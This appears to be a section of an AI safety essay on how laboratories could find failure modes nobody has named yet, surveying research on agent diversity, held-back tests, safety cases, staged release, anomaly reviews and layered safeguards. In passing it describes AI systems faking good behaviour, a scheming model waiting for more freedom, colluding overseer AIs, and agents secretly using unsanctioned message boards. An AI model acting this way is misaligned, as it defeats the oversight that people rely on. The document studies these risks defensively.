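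Some evidence suggests that people add variety. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared product ideas from students and language models. Prompting a model to reason step by step made its ideas more varied, but people working without AI still produced the most varied ideas. Thinking of products is very different from thinking of failure modes, though both are open-ended tasks.

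The evidence for writing first comes from groups of AI agents. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had such groups write more than 10,000 research proposals. In some groups, every agent wrote alone before any discussion, following the nominal group technique that psychologists developed for human meetings. These groups began with the most varied ideas. But groups built on GPT-5.1 stayed within a narrow range of ideas however the researchers organised them, so a good procedure can't fully make up for a model whose ideas vary little.

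At the $150 an hour that Chen and Wen's team at Anthropic paid, a human hypothesis that takes eight hours costs $1,200, enough to pay the model fees for about 300 hours of agent work. Alignment researchers also share the concepts of their field, and those surveyed before the emergent misalignment result did not expect it. A laboratory might therefore get more from people outside the field, such as accident investigators, than from more alignment researchers.

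### Assigned directions and novelty thresholds

Giving each agent a different starting direction takes far fewer resources and is meant to stop copies of a model from converging on one idea. As described earlier, this worked well for Wen and colleagues, but in Chen and colleagues' jailbreak experiment the extra variety soon disappeared. Directions probably work best when they are vague. Wen and colleagues report that detailed workflows written by people often made their agents perform worse.

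Giving agents different roles is not a reliable substitute. When Chen, Tong and colleagues told agents to act as experts from different fields, those groups produced the least varied proposals of any they compared. Groups of agents playing junior researchers produced the most varied ones. Their proposals scored slightly lower for quality, though the judge was the same model that had written them. Adding agents also did little, since going from three to seven raised the effective number of different proposals only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

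A laboratory could also stop agents from reading one another's results, so that they are less likely to converge. This can make results much worse when the agents are trying to improve a score. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from a run on sycophancy, the best method closed 17.1 percent of the gap instead of 23.3 percent, though they ran each condition only once. Isolation should do less harm in a search for unnamed failure modes, because the agents have no leading method to copy.

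Chen and colleagues also tried forcing agents away from familiar ideas. In two further runs, an agent could test a method only if a judge model with web access rated it above 60 out of 100 for surprise. Rejected agents could resubmit without limit. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking.

The novel methods did as well as the earlier ones or better on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the novel method for power seeking was far safer than the earlier one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than its predecessor and only slightly better than no training.

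Part of the rise in novelty is automatic, since the search excluded any method that the judge rated 60 or below. With unlimited attempts, some methods would also pass because the judge happened to rate them generously. On the judge's scale, a score in the sixties means a combination or component that most researchers would not think to try, while a new mechanism scores above 80.

A threshold would be riskier in a search for failure modes. The benchmarks in these runs could filter out surprising but useless methods, but a list of suspected failures has no such filter, so it could fill up with strange claims. Model judges also rarely give the most original ideas the highest scores, so the threshold might reject some of the hypotheses it is meant to find. Applying it to only part of the search would limit both risks.

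### Looking where researchers are unlikely to look

*The Alien Space of Science* searches directly for ideas that make sense but that existing researchers are unlikely to propose. A language model breaks 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method, and a program groups these into 273 recurring "idea atoms". Two small models then score combinations of three atoms. One estimates how likely the atoms are to appear together in a paper, as a measure of coherence. The other compares the combination with the past work of 39,791 authors to estimate whether any community of researchers is in a position to think of it. The method ranks all 3.35 million combinations, and a language model writes up those that are coherent but unlikely to occur to anyone.

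The study measured variety as the effective number of different ideas in a set of 300. This number would be 300 if no two ideas shared an atom.

| How the 300 ideas were chosen | Effective number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one idea per session | 57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one idea per session | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, all in one session | 183 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, all in one session | 198 |
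| Alien-science method | 225 |
| At random | 250 |

Claude's ideas became more than three times as varied when it could see the ones it had already proposed, so a laboratory can get much of the benefit just by having agents work from a shared list of earlier ideas. In a small blind test, experts rated the alien ideas as good overall as those Claude had proposed one per session.

A stricter test used only papers from before 2025 to predict combinations that appeared in 2025, including 1,411 that had not appeared in any earlier paper. A shortlist of 10,000, less than 1 percent of the possibilities, would contain about 12 of these new combinations by chance. Ranking by coherence alone found 29, adding a moderate weight for unfamiliarity found 40, and using a very high weight found none. The best setting therefore did better than chance but still missed 97 percent of the new combinations.

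Once a model has processed the papers, ranking every combination takes less than 15 minutes. But the method can only recombine existing concepts, so it addresses only the least demanding grade of unanticipated hypothesis. It also deliberately leaves out experimental results. To search for failure modes, a laboratory would have to build a new set of atoms from incident reports and descriptions of how people train and use models. Such a search might have turned up the idea of training a model on insecure code and then asking for its views on humans, but researchers would still have had to run the experiment to learn that the combination mattered.

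### Testing agents on failures held back from them

None of these arrangements comes with a measure of how well it finds new failure modes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing research agents on problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. Applied to failure modes, the test would take a model whose training ended in, say, December 2024 and check whether it could propose failures that people discovered in 2025 and 2026. One such test could run as follows:

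1. Researchers collect failures first described after the model's cut-off. For each one, they write down the cause and the effect that a matching hypothesis must state. For emergent misalignment, "fine-tuning can make a model misaligned" would be too vague, while "training on bad answers in one narrow area causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas" would count.
2. They add an equal number of decoys, which are claims that sounded just as plausible but that experiments did not bear out.
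3. They cut off the agent's internet access and ask it about later events, to check that nothing has leaked into its training data.
4. They describe how developers built and used models at the time, without hinting at any particular experiment, and ask for a ranked list of 200 hypotheses.
5. Judges who do not know which claims are decoys look for matches.

Suppose there are 12 real failures and 12 false claims used as decoys, and the agent's list matches four real failures and one decoy. It has found 33 percent of the real failures but also matched 8 percent of the decoys, so the 25-percentage-point difference is a fairer score. Without decoys, an agent could score well by listing almost everything that might go wrong. The ranking also matters, because a laboratory that can test only 20 hypotheses would never test a match ranked 150th.

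With only twelve failures in the test, an agent that finds four of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 10 to 65 percent. Bowkis and colleagues point out that older, weaker models have earlier training cut-offs and so allow more test questions, but results from those models may not apply to the newest agents.

The same test could show whether two lineages share blind spots. If each finds four of the 12 failures and their successes are unrelated, they should have one or two in common. If both find the same four, the second lineage has found no additional failures. The overlap would also provide some evidence about correlation, which researchers otherwise have to assume when they make capture-recapture estimates.

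Bowkis and colleagues also propose giving an agent the notes and code from a real project and measuring how well it continues the work. For example, an agent could receive Betley's files from just before the discovery of emergent misalignment, and it would succeed if it asked the new model about anything other than code. This tests whether an agent follows up on something odd, which a list of hypotheses does not show.

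However well designed, held-back tests can contain only failures that people eventually found, often because the effects were easy to see once someone looked. An agent could score well and still be unable to think of failures that people have not found. The tests also become less useful as new models train on the published answers. A laboratory could keep a newly discovered failure secret to preserve it as a test question, but other developers would then not be warned about it.

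### Forecasting the next generation's failures

Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast new or rare failures from the history of earlier models. Given how each past generation of models was trained, what those models could do and which failures were already known, the forecaster would learn to predict the failures that appeared in the next generation. Before a new training run, it could flag risky data and suggest which tests to build first.

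This is still only a proposal, and its biggest problem is the shortage of examples. Ten generations of models provide only nine steps from one generation to the next. Developers could pool their histories, but that would mean sharing private records of how they train models and what went wrong.

The records also contain only failures that somebody noticed. If every generation has had a fault that nobody has found, the forecaster would learn to predict that the fault is absent. It also cannot predict a new failure if it has to choose from a list of past ones, so it would have to write its predictions freely. Researchers could score these the same way as a held-back test.

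Some patterns might still apply to failures that no one has named. For example, the forecaster might learn that new abilities often bring new kinds of misbehaviour. Before the July 2026 cybersecurity test, that pattern could have been a reason to examine how large numbers of agents behave when they find a way to exchange messages, even if the forecaster could not predict the behaviour.

### Writing doubts into the safety case

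In a safety case, developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a given purpose in a given setting. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases formally since 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that safety cases for advanced AI mostly concern the decision to deploy a finished model, and present it as safe because "the developer cannot find issues with the system". This eliminative inference fails when the list of failure modes is incomplete.

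Feakins and colleagues draw an analogy to aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because test aircraft do not crash. A safety case should therefore start before training, influence choices such as what data to use, and stay under review until the developer retires the system.

One arrangement is to record doubts next to the claims they concern. An entry would state why a claim might be false, what evidence would show this, and who will check it and when. A doubt can be useful without naming a failure mode. If a safety case says that a group of agents cannot communicate, an entry such as "we have not looked for traffic between them" gives someone a reason to look. The record can also preserve hypotheses that reviewers found too strange to test, so later researchers can return to them.

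Writing doubts down takes little effort, but checking them takes time, and a long register is easy to ignore. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their effect on people's thinking and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. A register of doubts partly meets that criticism, since its purpose is to collect evidence against the conclusion, but it cannot include doubts about assumptions that people do not realise they are making.

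### Releasing a model with an incomplete list

A safety team can also reserve some probability for the catch-all hypothesis that the model has a fault nobody has described. Suppose it reserves 5 percent and accepts at most a 1 percent chance of serious harm. Even perfect results on tests for known failures cannot show that the model meets that standard. The team could release the model only under conditions where an undescribed fault would lead to serious harm at most one time in five.

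No one knows how much probability to reserve for serious faults that no test covers, and a company in a hurry could choose a convenient number. Fixing the number before testing begins and basing it on past surprises would help. If three of a company's last ten models had such a fault discovered after release, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next model a (3 + 1) / (10 + 2), or one in three, chance of having one. This estimate is crude, and the risk might well be higher for a much more capable model, but it is harder to argue down than a guess.

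The company can then limit the harm by releasing the model in stages. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a first stage of 10,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of triggering it, while a million conversations would almost certainly trigger it. The early stages should therefore allow only actions that people can undo, and the company should keep the previous model ready as a replacement. This makes the release slower and the model less useful at first.

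Staged release cannot catch every fault in time. Some faults appear only at scale, such as cooperation among a thousand agents, and a scheming model might wait until it has more freedom to act. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the first mistake could be catastrophic, so staged release helps only if the model cannot do irreparable damage in the early stages.

Each stage also needs a way for users and staff to report incidents, so that unexpected behavior noticed by one person can be turned into a test that everyone can use. A form that makes people choose from a list of known failures will lose some of the most useful information. The form should first ask for a plain description of what happened, and the full record of the model's actions should be kept with the report so that somebody can reinterpret it later.

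### Reviewing anomalies without a named failure

An anomaly review starts with unusual behaviour, so it can begin earlier than an incident report, which depends on someone recognising that something has gone wrong. A program might look for strange internal activity, unexpected network traffic or answers unlike those of the previous model, and a reviewer then tries to explain each case. The review addresses failures that people could see in the data but would not think to search for.

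Two of the discoveries described earlier suggest that this could work. Betley's team investigated a model's oddly low rating of its own alignment before they had a theory of what was wrong. Agents at OpenAI had been using unsanctioned message boards since May 2026, so a review of unexplained traffic might have found the boards before the attack in July.

The work is manageable if the program flags only a small share of conversations. Reviewing the strangest 1,000 of a million conversations, at five minutes each, would take about 83 hours. Agents could do much of this, but the auditors in the *AuditBench* experiment sometimes found evidence of an unfamiliar flaw and mistook it for sycophancy. Reviewers should therefore describe what they see before they classify it, and some should be humans or models from another lineage.

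Chen and colleagues suggest a tool for when a review finds a new failure. It would turn a few transcripts of the failure into a realistic test for it. Automated researchers could then start looking for a remedy.

An anomaly review looks for conversations that differ from the rest, so it would miss a fault that affects all of them equally, such as a model slightly weakening the judgement of everyone who uses it.

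### Do layered safeguards fail together?

Every arrangement has gaps, so a laboratory would want several. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the protection from combining safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. If ten safeguards each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10 percent if they always fail together.

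Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for training safe AI and judged which of seven general conditions could make each one fail. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current models: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and training a strong model on a weaker model's answers. They conclude that these three share almost all their weaknesses. All three could fail, for example, if capabilities advance in very large jumps, if models learn early to fake good behaviour, or if checking an answer is not much easier than producing it. The main difference is that collusion between AI systems threatens only the two techniques in which one AI supervises another.

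Other combinations look better, such as pairing debate between two AIs with editing a model's internal representations. Debate might expose a model that fakes good behaviour, but it fails if the debaters collude. Editing is less vulnerable to collusion but more vulnerable to faking. Both still depend on safety training carrying over to new situations as intended. Of the seven techniques, only Scientist AI, a proposed non-agentic system, avoids that weakness. It would probably be much less capable than ordinary models, so companies would have little incentive to use it.

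Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on reasoned judgement rather than measurement. They considered only training techniques, so their results do not show whether monitoring, safety cases and staged release would fail together. The seven conditions were all already known, so the parts of a combination that covers them might still share a weakness that nobody has identified.

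Incident reports, anomaly reviews and staged release all depend on somebody eventually seeing that a behaviour is harmful. A failure that looks like good behaviour could get past all three, so more safeguards of this kind would add little protection against it.

### Do people still add anything?

One objection to paying for human hypotheses is that starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' scores in the experiments described earlier. If agents don't need human guidance, a laboratory could spend the money on more agents instead.

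But Chen and colleagues measured this on failures that people had already named, studied and built benchmarks for. The agents could also tell from their scores when to abandon an idea. A team looking for unnamed failure modes has no score to help it recover from a bad start, so where it begins may matter more. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks while agents search for methods. Wen and colleagues likewise expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, and designing an evaluation means deciding what could go wrong.

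This reply gives a reason why the experiments do not settle the matter, but it is not evidence that people are good at finding unnamed failures. It is hard to test people on held-back discoveries, because they have already heard about them. A laboratory could instead ask people and agents to list separately the failures they expect before each release, then check which ones each had foreseen, though it might have to wait years for enough failures to compare them.
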